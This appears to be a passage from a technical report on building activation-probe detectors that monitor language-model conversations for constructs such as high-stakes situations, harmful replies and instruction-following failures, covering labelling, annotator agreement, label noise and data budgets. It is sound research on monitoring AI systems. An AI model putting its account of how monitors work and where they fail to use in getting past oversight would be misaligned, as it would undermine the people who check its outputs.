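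The definition must also specify the span of text that a label covers. One test prompt in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* combines a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona with a request for instructions on harassing people in the street. The whole prompt may deserve a positive label even though half of it is harmless. Annotators also need to know how much surrounding context they may use, because a request alone may not show whether the stakes are high. Looking up a stock price is routine, but the same paper notes that it becomes high-stakes when an agent supplies live trading information to a financial company.

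If a construct varies by degree, its definition has to specify either a scale or a yes-or-no label with a cut-off. Without a stated cut-off, annotators will use different ones.

Whose judgement counts depends on the construct. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, who know the linguistic patterns; members of the affected groups, who know how it feels to receive such text; and crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. Language models now commonly replace human labellers. Checkervarty kept an example of harm or instruction-following only if two language models both gave it the label it was written to have, and checked 30–40% of the examples by hand. This rule removes mislabelled examples, but probably many borderline ones too.

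Finally, the definition should list what it excludes. Checkervarty's test sets for instruction-following cover several kinds of failure, including unjustified refusal, contradicting a source the user supplied, and embellishing a text. Without such a list, annotators might disagree about whether an embellished answer still follows the instruction.

### "High-stakes" as a test case

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes its construct in three ways. The abstract describes a high-stakes interaction as one that might lead to significant harm. The introduction describes it as one where a language model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. The conclusion mentions significant harm to the user. These descriptions don't cover all the same cases. Advice on a large charitable donation has substantial consequences but need not risk harm,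 and a request for help harassing a stranger endangers someone other than the user.

None of the three went into the labelling prompt, which only instructed GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to use its prior knowledge to judge whether "the situation" was high-stakes. GPT-4o therefore supplied the systematised concept, and nobody wrote it down. One positive training example is a complaint about negligence at a construction site that doesn't involve a language model at all. The paper acknowledges that the concept is "fuzzy, subjective and context-dependent" and that its probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's interpretation.

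The researchers were more explicit about degree. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and its own confidence on the same scale. Texts rated 8 to 10 for stakes were labelled high-stakes, and those rated 1 to 3 were labelled low-stakes. The researchers dropped texts rated 4 to 7, along with any that had a low confidence rating. The confidence cut-off is 8 in most of the paper but 6 in one appendix. The researchers also filtered the test data this way, so the published AUROC, which averages about 0.92 across outside datasets, measures performance on clear cases.

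Removing ambiguous texts from the test data can raise a detector's AUROC without improving the detector. Suppose texts are spread evenly over the ratings 1 to 10, and a detector's score is the rating plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. If ratings of 6 and above count as positive, the AUROC is 0.86 on all texts, 0.94 without the texts rated 4 to 7, and 0.68 on those texts alone. The test data should include ambiguous texts, ideally with results on them reported separately, because a deployed detector will be run on them. Dropping them from the training data is sensible, since their labels may be mostly noise.

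### Delineating four constructs

Abdelwahab and colleagues call turning a name into labelled examples "delineation". They did it for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, starting each with a draft definition. GPT-4o wrote examples without seeing the draft, and the researchers labelled them independently, using both the draft and their intuitions. They then added features that their intuitions relied on but the draft lacked, and removed features that turned out not to matter. The definitions were final after two or three rounds. The final definition of envy, for example, was resentment or discontent at an advantage that a person wants and lacks but someone else seems to have.

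As templates for the examples, they used 30,000 passages from English books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, each with one to three sentences about people. They did not choose the templates with a construct in mind, so the sentence patterns could not reveal the labels. For each template, GPT-4o wrote a matching pair of passages, in settings from sport to politics. One template describes a woman who spends a day and a night baking brown bread with her daughter's help. In the positive version for ambition, a woman works day and night developing innovative apps, while in the negative version she spends an evening and a morning sorting family albums.

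The researchers removed pairs that named the construct or used a close synonym. GPT-4o relabelled every passage using a separate prompt that included the definition. The researchers kept a pair only if its two passages received opposite labels. They refined this prompt until it was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 manually labelled examples. The table gives the prompt's final accuracy for each construct, followed by the accuracy of probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B.

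| Construct | Examples | Labelling prompt vs people | Probe, layer 1 | Probe, layer 15 | Probe, layer 32 | Layer 15, 40 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 98% | 81% | 91% | 92% | 78% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 92% | 83% | 90% | 92% | 73% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 92% | 79% | 96% | 95% | 74% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 93% | 84% | 95% | 94% | 82% |

Limiting a probe to 40 weights lowered its score by 13 to 22 points at layer 15 but only 6 to 13 at layer 32. At layer 1, though, a democracy probe with 80 weights scored 88%, compared with 79% for one with all 4,096, probably because the larger probe overfitted.

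Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to about 50%, and so did replacing the input with random tokens. The probes therefore need meaningful input, but they could still be relying on word choice, since a classifier that only counted words would also lose its accuracy on random tokens. This is a real concern because averaged token vectors that no layer had yet processed gave 87% accuracy on ambition.

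The design of the pairs helps explain that figure. The two passages share a sentence pattern but differ in subject, and "innovative apps" beside "family albums" strongly hints at which passage shows the construct. The prompt made this worse by requiring negative examples to be irrelevant to the construct and not to show its opposite. Passages about someone abandoning a goal would be useful hard negatives, but this requirement should make them rare. Pairs that changed only the character's attitude to the same activity would test the definition more strictly.

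Some labels also stretch the definitions. The definition of democracy includes decision-making power for the people, equal rights, the rule of law and accountable leaders. Yet one positive example is just a woman suggesting that "perhaps the online community could decide". The example has at most one of these features, so the labels seem to follow prototype theory even though the definition reads like a classical one. A user looking for discussions of systems of government would get many unwanted results.

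The researchers then tried the probes on longer texts. For each construct, GPT-4o wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences, with the construct present only in the two sentences that link the three paragraphs. The researchers used the labelling prompt to check every sentence. Averaged over the stories, the output of the last-token ambition probe at layer 13 rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below it elsewhere. In one passage, probes for ambition and investigation responded to different parts of the same sentence. In Llama-3-8B, the best layer for tracking a construct ranged from 7 for democracy to 31 for investigation.

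A probe on the running average of all activations so far did not show the pattern. Abdelwahab and colleagues take this as evidence that detecting a construct involves more than pooling words. But a running average over hundreds of words would dilute a short signal in any case. Averaging the uncontextualised vectors within each sentence would have been a fairer test.

### How far annotators agree

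Before trusting labels, one can check whether people who apply the definition separately reach the same answers. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

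Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 texts, and each marks 90 as positive. By chance they would both say positive on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of texts and both say negative on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$, so $p_e = 0.82$. Kappa is then only $0.08/0.18 = 0.44$, because they agree on 85 positives but just 5 negatives, and disagree on the other 10 texts. If each had marked half the texts as positive, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

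In the Toronto study, four annotators labelled 397 passages for ambition and 500 for envy. Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.75 for both constructs, which is "substantial" agreement by a common convention. If the labels were evenly balanced, a kappa of 0.75 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 87.5% of passages.

Annotators could also flag a passage as borderline. Before testing the labelling prompt, the researchers removed passages on which the annotators were divided or too unsure, which left 360 for ambition and 471 for envy. The 98% and 93% in the table are therefore accuracies on the clearer cases. If the prompt had been right on half of the removed passages, its accuracy would have been about 93.5% for ambition and 90.5% for envy. Investigation and democracy had only one annotator, so the researchers could not measure agreement.

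People agreed less about whether a text was high-stakes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the researchers rated 20 texts from each of six test sets, with two raters per text. After they reduced the ratings to high or low, the raters agreed with each other on 77.6% of texts and with GPT-4o on 86.7%. On Aya Redteaming, a collection of prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour, the two raters agreed on only 58.3%. Many of its prompts depend on cultural background, such as one requesting a funny story about sati, the historical practice of widow-burning.

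The paper takes the higher agreement with GPT-4o as a sign that GPT-4o's labels are consistent and close to human judgement. This is plausible. Two raters who each independently depart from a common standard on 13.3% of texts agree when both follow it or both depart from it, which happens on $0.867^2 + 0.133^2 \approx 77\%$ of texts, almost exactly the observed rate. But the standard raters share with GPT-4o may differ from the construct a user has in mind. These figures also exclude middling ratings, on which agreement would probably be lower.

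### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a share $\eta$ of the test labels are wrong at random, and a detector with true accuracy $a$ makes its mistakes independently of them. The detector matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta.$$

If 8% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector's measured accuracy is only 92%, and a detector with a true accuracy of 96% has a measured accuracy of 88.6%. With balanced classes and the same label error rate $\eta$ in each, a perfect detector's measured AUROC is also only $1-\eta$.

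The democracy probe in the Toronto study apparently exceeds this limit, since it matched 96% of labels from a prompt that was 92% accurate. The prompt's labels may have been more accurate on the final dataset than on the manually labelled passages, because the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. The probe may also have learned some of the prompt's errors. If both percentages held for the same passages, the probe would agree with the human annotator on between 88% and 96% of them. Finding the exact figure would require comparing the probe with human labels directly.

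Random errors in the training labels do less damage than consistent ones. With balanced classes and the same error rate $\eta$ in each, random errors shrink the difference in means to $(1-2\eta)(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$ on average but leave its direction unchanged, so more data can compensate. Consistent errors change the direction. Adcock and Collier distinguish random error, which makes repeated measurements inconsistent, from bias, which pushes them the same way. If a labelling model marks every mention of a hospital as high-stakes, more labels from it will only make the probe better at detecting hospitals.

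### One label or several

When annotators disagree, the text usually gets a single label through adjudication, in which the annotators discuss it or a majority or an expert decides. Adjudication corrects slips, and discussion often uncovers a gap in the definition that a new rule can close. A monitor also has to either flag a text or not, so someone must eventually decide which texts count.

Annotators may still disagree after reading the definition carefully, and their disagreement may be information about the construct. Wallach and colleagues recommend asking whether a concept is contested, because people with different experiences may reasonably understand it differently. A majority vote hides this disagreement. If three of four annotators call a message coercive, it gets the same label as a message on which all four agree, and nobody can later check whether the dissenter saw something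 the others missed.

Logistic regression can use the annotators' votes as labels, because its loss accepts any $y$ between 0 and 1. If three of four annotators apply the construct to a text, then $y = 0.75$, and the loss is smallest when the probe outputs 0.75. The probe therefore estimates the fraction of annotators who would apply the construct, such as the fraction who would call a person of a given height "tall". This method needs several annotators per text, and their votes mean little if some of them misunderstood the task.

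Keeping the votes also shows how much accuracy is possible. Suppose annotators agree on 80% of texts and split evenly on the rest. No detector can match one randomly chosen annotator on more than half of the divided texts, so its accuracy against that annotator can't exceed 90%. A detector with 89% accuracy would then be close to the best possible, though without the votes it would appear to have plenty of room for improvement. The sensible compromise is to adjudicate to reach a decision but keep the original votes, and to report accuracy separately for texts on which annotators agreed and disagreed.

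A user who invents a construct decides what it means, so another annotator's agreement with the user measures how well the written definition conveys what the user has in mind. If a colleague who has only the definition gives the same labels as the user on 95% of a varied sample, a language model with the same definition has a fair chance of labelling thousands of texts correctly. If they agree on 70%, the user should go through the disagreements and revise the definition before paying for more labels.

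## How many labelled examples does a new construct need?

In practice, a new construct needs far fewer labelled texts than the hundreds of thousands required by the worst-case bound given earlier. In the most detailed measurements, which Checkervarty published in October 2026, the three constructs tested needed between a few dozen and several hundred. Most of the difference between them comes from whether examples of one kind of conversation help a probe detect the construct in other kinds.

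An earlier result on truthfulness pointed the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular test of truthfulness, was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets. Training on 41 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%, and accuracy generally rose as the researchers added tasks. Yet 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so 410 varied examples did roughly the job of 32,800. (Neither count includes another 100 examples per dataset, which the researchers used to choose the parts of the model to read.)

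The usual advice since then has been to collect more kinds of data rather than more examples of each kind. Kramár and colleagues also found that their probes needed diverse training data to generalise broadly. But a user can't tell from this advice how many examples of each kind are enough, or whether diversity matters equally for every construct.

### Learning curves for three constructs

A learning curve plots performance on unseen texts against the number of training examples. Checkervarty plotted these curves for high-stakes situations, replies harmful to a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The tests used 6,462 conversations in 14 evaluation sets, four for each of the first two constructs and six for the third. Each set represents one kind of conversation. The high-stakes sets are open-ended chats, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and agents calling software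 tools. Each instruction-following set includes a different type of failure, such as refusing a harmless question or answering the previous question again.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. A general prompt gave them a definition of the construct and one example, while a detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, usually with eight random draws at each size. The table shows results for probes on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, with the detailed prompt. Each AUROC is an average over the four models that wrote the conversations.

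| Construct | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples | Loss from using 80 instead of 590, by generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.007 to 0.024 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.013 to 0.055 |
| Instruction-following | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.076 to 0.208 |

A high-stakes detector loses very little when trained on only 80 examples, but 80 are too few for instruction-following with any of the four generators. The best generator also depends on the number of examples. For instruction-following, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's conversations gave the best probe at 590 examples (0.93), but at 80 examples they gave a worse probe (0.72) than Llama-3.3-70B's (0.80).

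With the general prompt, instruction-following probes averaged only 0.71 at 590 examples. Those trained on Llama's conversations fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. Perhaps the larger sets let the probes fit patterns in the generator's text that don't occur in the evaluation data.

Checkervarty repeated the experiment on three smaller models. Instruction-following again needed the most data on Qwen3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B. On Llama-3.2-1B, going from 10 to 590 examples raised the instruction-following probe's AUROC by only 0.06, even with the detailed prompt. High-stakes and harmful probes still learned on that model, so it probably lacks a usable linear representation of whether a reply follows its instruction, and more labels are unlikely to help.

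These counts all leave out the labelled development sets that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training each probe. Those sets contained 1,908 conversations for high-stakes, 290 for harmful and 404 for instruction-following, and came from the same sources as the evaluation sets. A user with only 80 synthetic examples might therefore do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

### The half-gain size

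To compare curves that start and finish at different heights, Checkervarty fitted each with the function

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}},$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUROC after $n$ examples, $L$ is the floor, $U$ is the plateau that the curve approaches, and $k$ controls its steepness. The remaining parameter, $m$, is the half-gain size. At $n = m$ the denominator is 2, so the probe has made half of its eventual gain.

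The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes, 22 for harmful and 164 for instruction-following. If two curves both have $L = 0.5$, $U = 0.9$ and $k = 1$, training on 80 examples gives an AUROC of 0.81 when the half-gain size $m$ is 22 and 0.63 when it is 164. Few users would settle for half the gain, so $m$ examples would usually be too small a budget. Reaching 90% of the gain takes $9m$ examples at $k = 1$, which is 198 and 1,476 in these two cases, but only $3m$ on a steeper curve with $k = 2$.

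This function is a reasonable choice. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the remaining gap $U - A(n)$ is about $(U-L)(m/n)^k$, a power law. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of learning-curve fitting, reports that power laws often fit well, although no single form fits best in every case.

The fits are noisy. On a third of the curves, the 95% interval for $m$ spans more than a factor of ten. Checkervarty also left out 68 almost flat curves because they have no meaningful half-gain size. Of these, 49 were instruction-following curves that never rose above chance. The median of 164 therefore describes only the cases in which the probe learned something and understates how hard the construct was.

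Even so, the construct matters more than the recipe. The evaluation set accounted for 42–45% of the variance in $\log m$, and most of that came from which construct the set belonged to. The generator, the probed model and the level of prompt detail together accounted for less than 10%. Checkervarty then looked for a property of the evaluation data that would predict the half-gain size. None of the 118 candidates predicted it better than the construct's own average, which a user with a new construct doesn't have.

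### Why more of one kind does not replace another

Instruction-following may have needed more data partly because it had six kinds, while the other constructs had four. The extra kinds can't fully explain the difference, because even if examples of one kind never helped with another, six kinds would need only one and a half times as much data as four.

To see what else was going on, Checkervarty divided each training set by kind and compared three learning curves for each evaluation set. One used only examples of the matching kind, one used the whole mixture, and one used the mixture without the matching kind. This coverage test gives three statistics:

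- $R$ is the half-gain size of the mixture divided by that of the matching kind alone. If the kinds are interchangeable, $R = 1$. If the other kinds are useless, only one example in $K$ helps in an even mixture of $K$ kinds, so $R = K$.
- $G$ is the gain from the mixture without the matching kind, as a fraction of the gain from the whole mixture.
- $T$ is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. It needs no learning curve, and a user can compute it from generated examples alone.

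Checkervarty ran the test on generated conversations and again on real ones from the development sets. The table gives medians, and its last column is an estimate of $R$ explained below.

| Construct and data | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, mixture | $R$ | $G$ | $T$ | $R$ estimated from $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
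| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Harmful, generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.8 |
| Harmful, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Instruction-following, generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| Instruction-following, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 5.1 |

($R$ is a median of ratios, so it need not equal the ratio of the two medians beside it.)

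Within a single kind, the three constructs need similar amounts of data, with half-gain sizes from 7 to 17. The amounts differ much more when the probe has to handle every kind. On generated data, instruction-following needed almost ten times as many examples as the other constructs with a mixture of kinds, but only 1.6 times as many with the matching kind alone. On a logarithmic scale, poor transfer between kinds accounts for 79% of the difference on generated data and 66% on real data.

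More examples of one kind of conversation can't make up for having none of another. Suppose that positives and negatives differ by 2 on only the first coordinate in one kind of conversation, and by 2 on only the second coordinate in another. Training on the first kind gives the direction $(2, 0)$, which assigns the same score to positives and negatives of the second kind, for an AUROC of 0.5. Adding a thousand more examples of the first kind would only make the estimate of $(2, 0)$ more precise. Training on an even mixture gives $(1, 1)$, which separates positives from negatives in both kinds.

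A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusal performed near chance on every other kind of instruction failure, presumably because it had learned to recognise refusals and little else. Transfer to refusals was much better. Training on a set with no refusals still gave 85% of the full training set's gain on the refusal test.

Testing the probe on the other kinds is a safer way to spot such problems than measuring the angles between different kinds' directions. Checkervarty found these directions about equally close to perpendicular under all three constructs, including high-stakes, where transfer was excellent. Nearly perpendicular directions can still work for each other's examples if the classes are far apart. Suppose the two class means lie 10 units apart, the spread within each class is 1 unit in every direction, and another kind's direction has a cosine of only 0.2 with the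 best one. Along that direction the means are still 2 units apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

### Turning transfer into a budget

Checkervarty turns $T$ into an estimate of $R$ by drawing a straight line between two extremes. Perfect transfer ($T = 1$) should give $R = 1$, and transfer no better than chance ($T = 0.5$) should give $R = K$. The line through these points is

$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T).$$

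For the generated data, the calculations are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{high-stakes:} &\quad 1 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.02 \approx 1.1,\\
\text{harmful:} &\quad 1 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.14 \approx 1.8,\\
\text{instruction-following:} &\quad 1 + 2 \times 5 \times 0.20 = 3.0.
\end{aligned}$$

The measured values were about 1, 2 and 5. Multiplying the estimate by the half-gain size for one kind gives about 8 examples for high-stakes and 13 for harmful, reasonably close to the measured 8 and 18. For instruction-following it gives 33, but the mixture needed 117. The rule therefore underestimates the number of examples where the budget matters most, and a user would still need several times the half-gain size to get near the plateau.

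The main reason seems to be that generated conversations transfer too well. For instruction-following, $T$ was 0.80 on generated conversations and 0.59 on real ones. With the real figure, the rule gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured $R$ on 12 of 14 evaluation sets for real data, but on only 8 of 13 for generated data. Even a modest number of real examples of each kind would therefore make the rule more reliable, though it was appealing partly because it didn't need any.

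$R$ can also fall outside the two extremes. For the kind in which an assistant repeats its earlier answer in a long chat, $R$ was 32 on generated data, far above the supposed maximum of 6. Apparently, examples of other kinds can mislead a probe as well as fail to help it. For the doctor–patient dialogues, $R$ was 0.6, so the mixture worked better than the matching kind alone.

The estimate also depends on how the user divides the construct. If a construct has two kinds with no transfer between them, then $K = 2$, $T = 0.5$ and $\hat{R} = 2$. If the user splits each kind into two interchangeable halves, $K$ becomes 4 and average transfer rises to 0.67, because each kind now has perfect transfer with one of the other three. The rule then gives $\hat{R} = 3$, but the true value is still 2 because half of the mixture is still useful for any given kind. Merging kinds that have almost perfect transfer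 between them before applying the rule would avoid this overestimate.

A sensible first step for a new construct is to list the kinds of example it should cover, generate a few dozen of each, and test how well a detector trained on one kind works on the others. If transfer is high, another hundred examples of any kind will probably be enough. If it is low, each kind needs its own examples, and finding a kind missing from the list is more useful than adding examples of those already on it.

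### A plateau below the ceiling

When a learning curve flattens, more examples of the same sort won't help, but the detector may still be worse than it could be. Checkervarty estimated a ceiling for each construct by training the same type of probe on the evaluation data and testing it only on held-out portions. The ceiling was about 0.98 for all three constructs, well above most plateaus reached with generated data.

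With real examples of the matching kind, the fitted plateaus were 0.99 to 1.00. With generated examples meant to be of the same kind, they were about 0.95 for the high-stakes and harmful constructs but 0.84 for instruction-following. The generators left out something about how instruction-following failures look in the evaluation data, and adding 500 more conversations with the same omission doesn't fix that.

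Changing the generation prompt can have a large effect on a probe's AUROC. For six evaluation sets, Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read the data and write five different generation prompts. On one set, the resulting probes differed by 0.23 AUROC at 590 examples. Among prompts that stayed close to the evaluation data, however, the half-gain size varied by a factor of only about 1.2. The prompt therefore changed $U$ in the fitted curve but left $m$ roughly the same. A prompt that is too brief can also lower AUROC. For one kind, a prompt of a few sentences omitted the form of the test, and the probe finished 0.23 below one trained with the detailed prompt.

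Adversarial examples were of limited use. Checkervarty had language models write conversations meant to fool each probe, then retrained the probe on the ones that succeeded. Ten rounds raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction-following, 0.05 for high-stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful, but the method never beat the best ordinary training set. A few real examples may help more. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, adding 32 labelled examples from the target data to a synthetic training set raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

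### When positives are scarce

For a rare construct, a user may have only a handful of genuine positive examples but plenty of ordinary text to use as negatives. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the extra negatives help. They trained probes on 1 to 10 spam emails, with either 1,750 legitimate emails or only as many legitimate emails as spam. They did the same with dishonest answers from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes, using 340 honest answers as the large set of negatives.

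Averaged over the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught an additional 9.3% of the spam and 3.4% of the dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain almost disappeared.

This is roughly what one should expect from the difference in means. If activations within each class have variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, the noise in each coordinate of the estimated direction has variance

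$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right),$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Five of each give $0.4\sigma^2$. Five positives and 1,750 negatives give just over $0.2\sigma^2$, the same as ten of each. In the idealised case used earlier, with 2,304 coordinates and means six standard deviations apart, AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.87. Beyond that point, more negatives are almost worthless to this method, because nearly all of the remaining noise comes from the five positives.

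The benefit did not clearly extend to a different kind of spam. On text messages, probes trained on 1 to 10 spam emails gained 0.012 in AUROC from the extra negatives but caught 3.1% less of the spam at a 1% false positive rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim had also removed every email that the model misclassified when asked directly. They did this to test whether a probe could find information already in the model, but it means that the model could classify all the remaining emails correctly without a probe. Results could be much worse on constructs that the model classifies less reliably.

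A user can also have a language model write additional positives based on the real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim call this upsampling and tested it on spam using GPT-4o-mini. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and helped the probes catch 10.4% more spam at a 1% false positive rate, which was about as good as having twice as many real examples. Averaged over all 13 types of probe, tripling was best. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance generally fell, especially when there were very few real examples. They suggest that the probes had begun to overfit to the style of the generated emails, some of which were highly similar to one another. In terms of the coverage test, upsampling adds more examples of the kinds a user already has but is unlikely to add new kinds.

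Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters and up, and the trend was clearest with 1 to 10 positives. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes outperformed the 4-billion-parameter model, notably on text messages.

The type of probe also matters when data are scarce. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that averaging over tokens worked best on small training sets, while probes that learn which tokens to weight needed more examples before they outperformed it. Tillman and Mossing got better results from the same number of labels by adding a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and probing the model's activations at the end of the question. This helped most when labels were few, but it required running the model again on every text. Putting up to 32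 labelled examples in a prompt did not improve the model's own answers and often made them worse.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probes when labelled examples are limited, since a probe on a few meaningful features should have less to learn. The tests covered 113 datasets, with 2 to 1,024 training examples. They used validation data to choose the best probe, first from several ordinary types and then from the same types plus sparse autoencoder probes. Adding the sparse autoencoder probes brought no average improvement at any training size.

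### How far three constructs can support a rule

Checkervarty's claim that transfer determines how much data a construct needs rests on only three constructs. A measure unrelated to data need would have a one in six chance of ranking three constructs correctly. Repeating the experiment with other generators, probed models and real data makes the measurements more reliable, but doesn't increase the number of constructs. Within instruction-following, $T$ did not help predict which of the six kinds would need the most data.

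Besides transfer, the constructs differ in how well topic predicts the label and in how broad they are. Topic often indicates whether a situation is high-stakes, but contrast pairs rule out this shortcut in the instruction-following sets and most of the harm sets. Instruction-following is also unusually broad. Its negatives range from needless refusals to biased answers, and a stricter designer might have split them into six constructs with a detector for each. How much data a construct needs therefore depends partly on how broadly it is defined.

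The finding that one kind needs only about 7 to 17 examples to reach half its gain has better support, since it comes from all three constructs and from both generated and real data. It also fits the truthfulness result, where ten examples per dataset were enough. Users can reasonably expect to need tens of examples per kind rather than thousands, if the probed model represents the construct at all. They will have to measure how many kinds need separate coverage.

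Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets cover a much wider range, from the occupations of historical figures to whether one sentence follows from another. But they tested only eight of them on data that differed systematically from the training set, so their results can't show whether transfer between kinds predicts how many labelled examples a construct needs more generally. Testing this would take a few dozen constructs, each with several labelled kinds and a full learning curve.

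## Can detection scale to hundreds or thousands of constructs?

Making another detector is very cheap. For the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues built detectors for sets of 500 constructs and later for about 16,000, and the training examples cost less than a cent per construct. Running that many detectors at once is harder because each one adds its own false alarms, so an accuracy that would be fine for a single detector may be far too low for 500.

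### From a description to a direction

AxBench starts from short descriptions in ordinary language, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling", and applies the same steps to each.

1. GPT-4o-mini classifies the construct as text, code or mathematics, and the software draws 72 instructions of that genre from a pool.
2. GPT-4o-mini answers each instruction while working the construct into its answer. These 72 answers are the positives.
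3. The software draws another 72 instructions from all three genres, 70% of them text. The model under study, Gemma-2-2B or the larger Gemma-2-9B, answers them without any added prompt. All constructs share these negatives, which saves money.
4. Each method fits a direction to the activations of every token at one layer. A token takes the label of the whole text it belongs to.
5. The test uses about 72 new texts per construct, including hard negatives. To make these, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the construct, finds an unrelated sense of each, and writes texts that use the word in that sense.

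For a construct about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. Such texts test whether a detector merely responds to a word, but they don't test near misses in meaning. For example, a coercion detector might be tested on a text about the printing press, when a joking threat between friends would be more useful. Some constructs get no hard negatives because the prompt instructs GPT-4o-mini to skip constructs that are very broad or that name a specific technical term or fact.

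The table shows mean AUROC over the constructs and the range across four layers, two from each Gemma model. The last column shows a language model's ratings of steering, from 0 to 2. Steering pushes a model's answers towards a construct, for example by adding the construct's direction to the activations.

| Method | Detection, mean AUROC | Range across layers | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.921–0.955 | 0.239 |
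| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.933–0.946 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.869–0.966 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.910–0.943 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.907–0.924 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | 0.904–0.931 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.631–0.755 | 0.165 |

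The top three detection methods are statistically tied. Their averages don't show how much scores vary across constructs, and Wu and colleagues show this variation only by plotting a curve for each construct. If 450 of 500 constructs scored 0.98 and the other 50 averaged 0.60, the mean would still be 0.942. The scores for single constructs are also noisy. With 36 positive and 36 negative examples, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.03.

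### What an average of 0.94 leaves open

The word-count classifier does not use activations, yet it scores only 0.028 below the best method. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to statistical biases in text written by language models. Vocabulary alone may therefore be enough to achieve most of the other detectors' performance on this benchmark.

A detector can also score well by recognising a construct's genre instead of the construct itself. For a coding construct, all the positives answer coding instructions, but only 15% of the ordinary negatives do. A detector that recognised only code would rank every positive above 85% of those negatives and tie it with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.925.

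Authorship is also a confound, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the training negatives, so a direction can partly encode the difference between their styles. This should show up on the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, but the published averages pool them with the ordinary ones. If half of the test negatives were hard, a detector that only picked up GPT-4o-mini's style would still score 0.75.

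Wu and colleagues labeled a text positive if they had asked GPT-4o-mini to include the construct, whether or not the result was a good example of it. When they had the model rate the finished texts, its ratings reached an AUROC of only 0.929. Part of the shortfall is probably due to the rating scale, which has just three levels and so produces many ties. The rest may come from wrong labels or unclear descriptions.

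Finally, the constructs came from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features found by sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues warn that its descriptions favour particular words and miss abstract ideas. Because the features were found in a model's activations, the list probably also favours constructs that the model represents along a single direction. A user-defined construct such as coercion has no such advantage, so its detector may not reach 0.94.

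Wu and colleagues also tested detection when positives are rare. They added 3,600 negatives per construct, so that about 1% of texts were positive, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the detector flags). The methods' ranking stayed roughly the same. However, they chose each threshold to maximise F1, apparently on the same test data, whereas a deployed detector has to use a threshold fixed beforehand.

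### Sixteen thousand detectors

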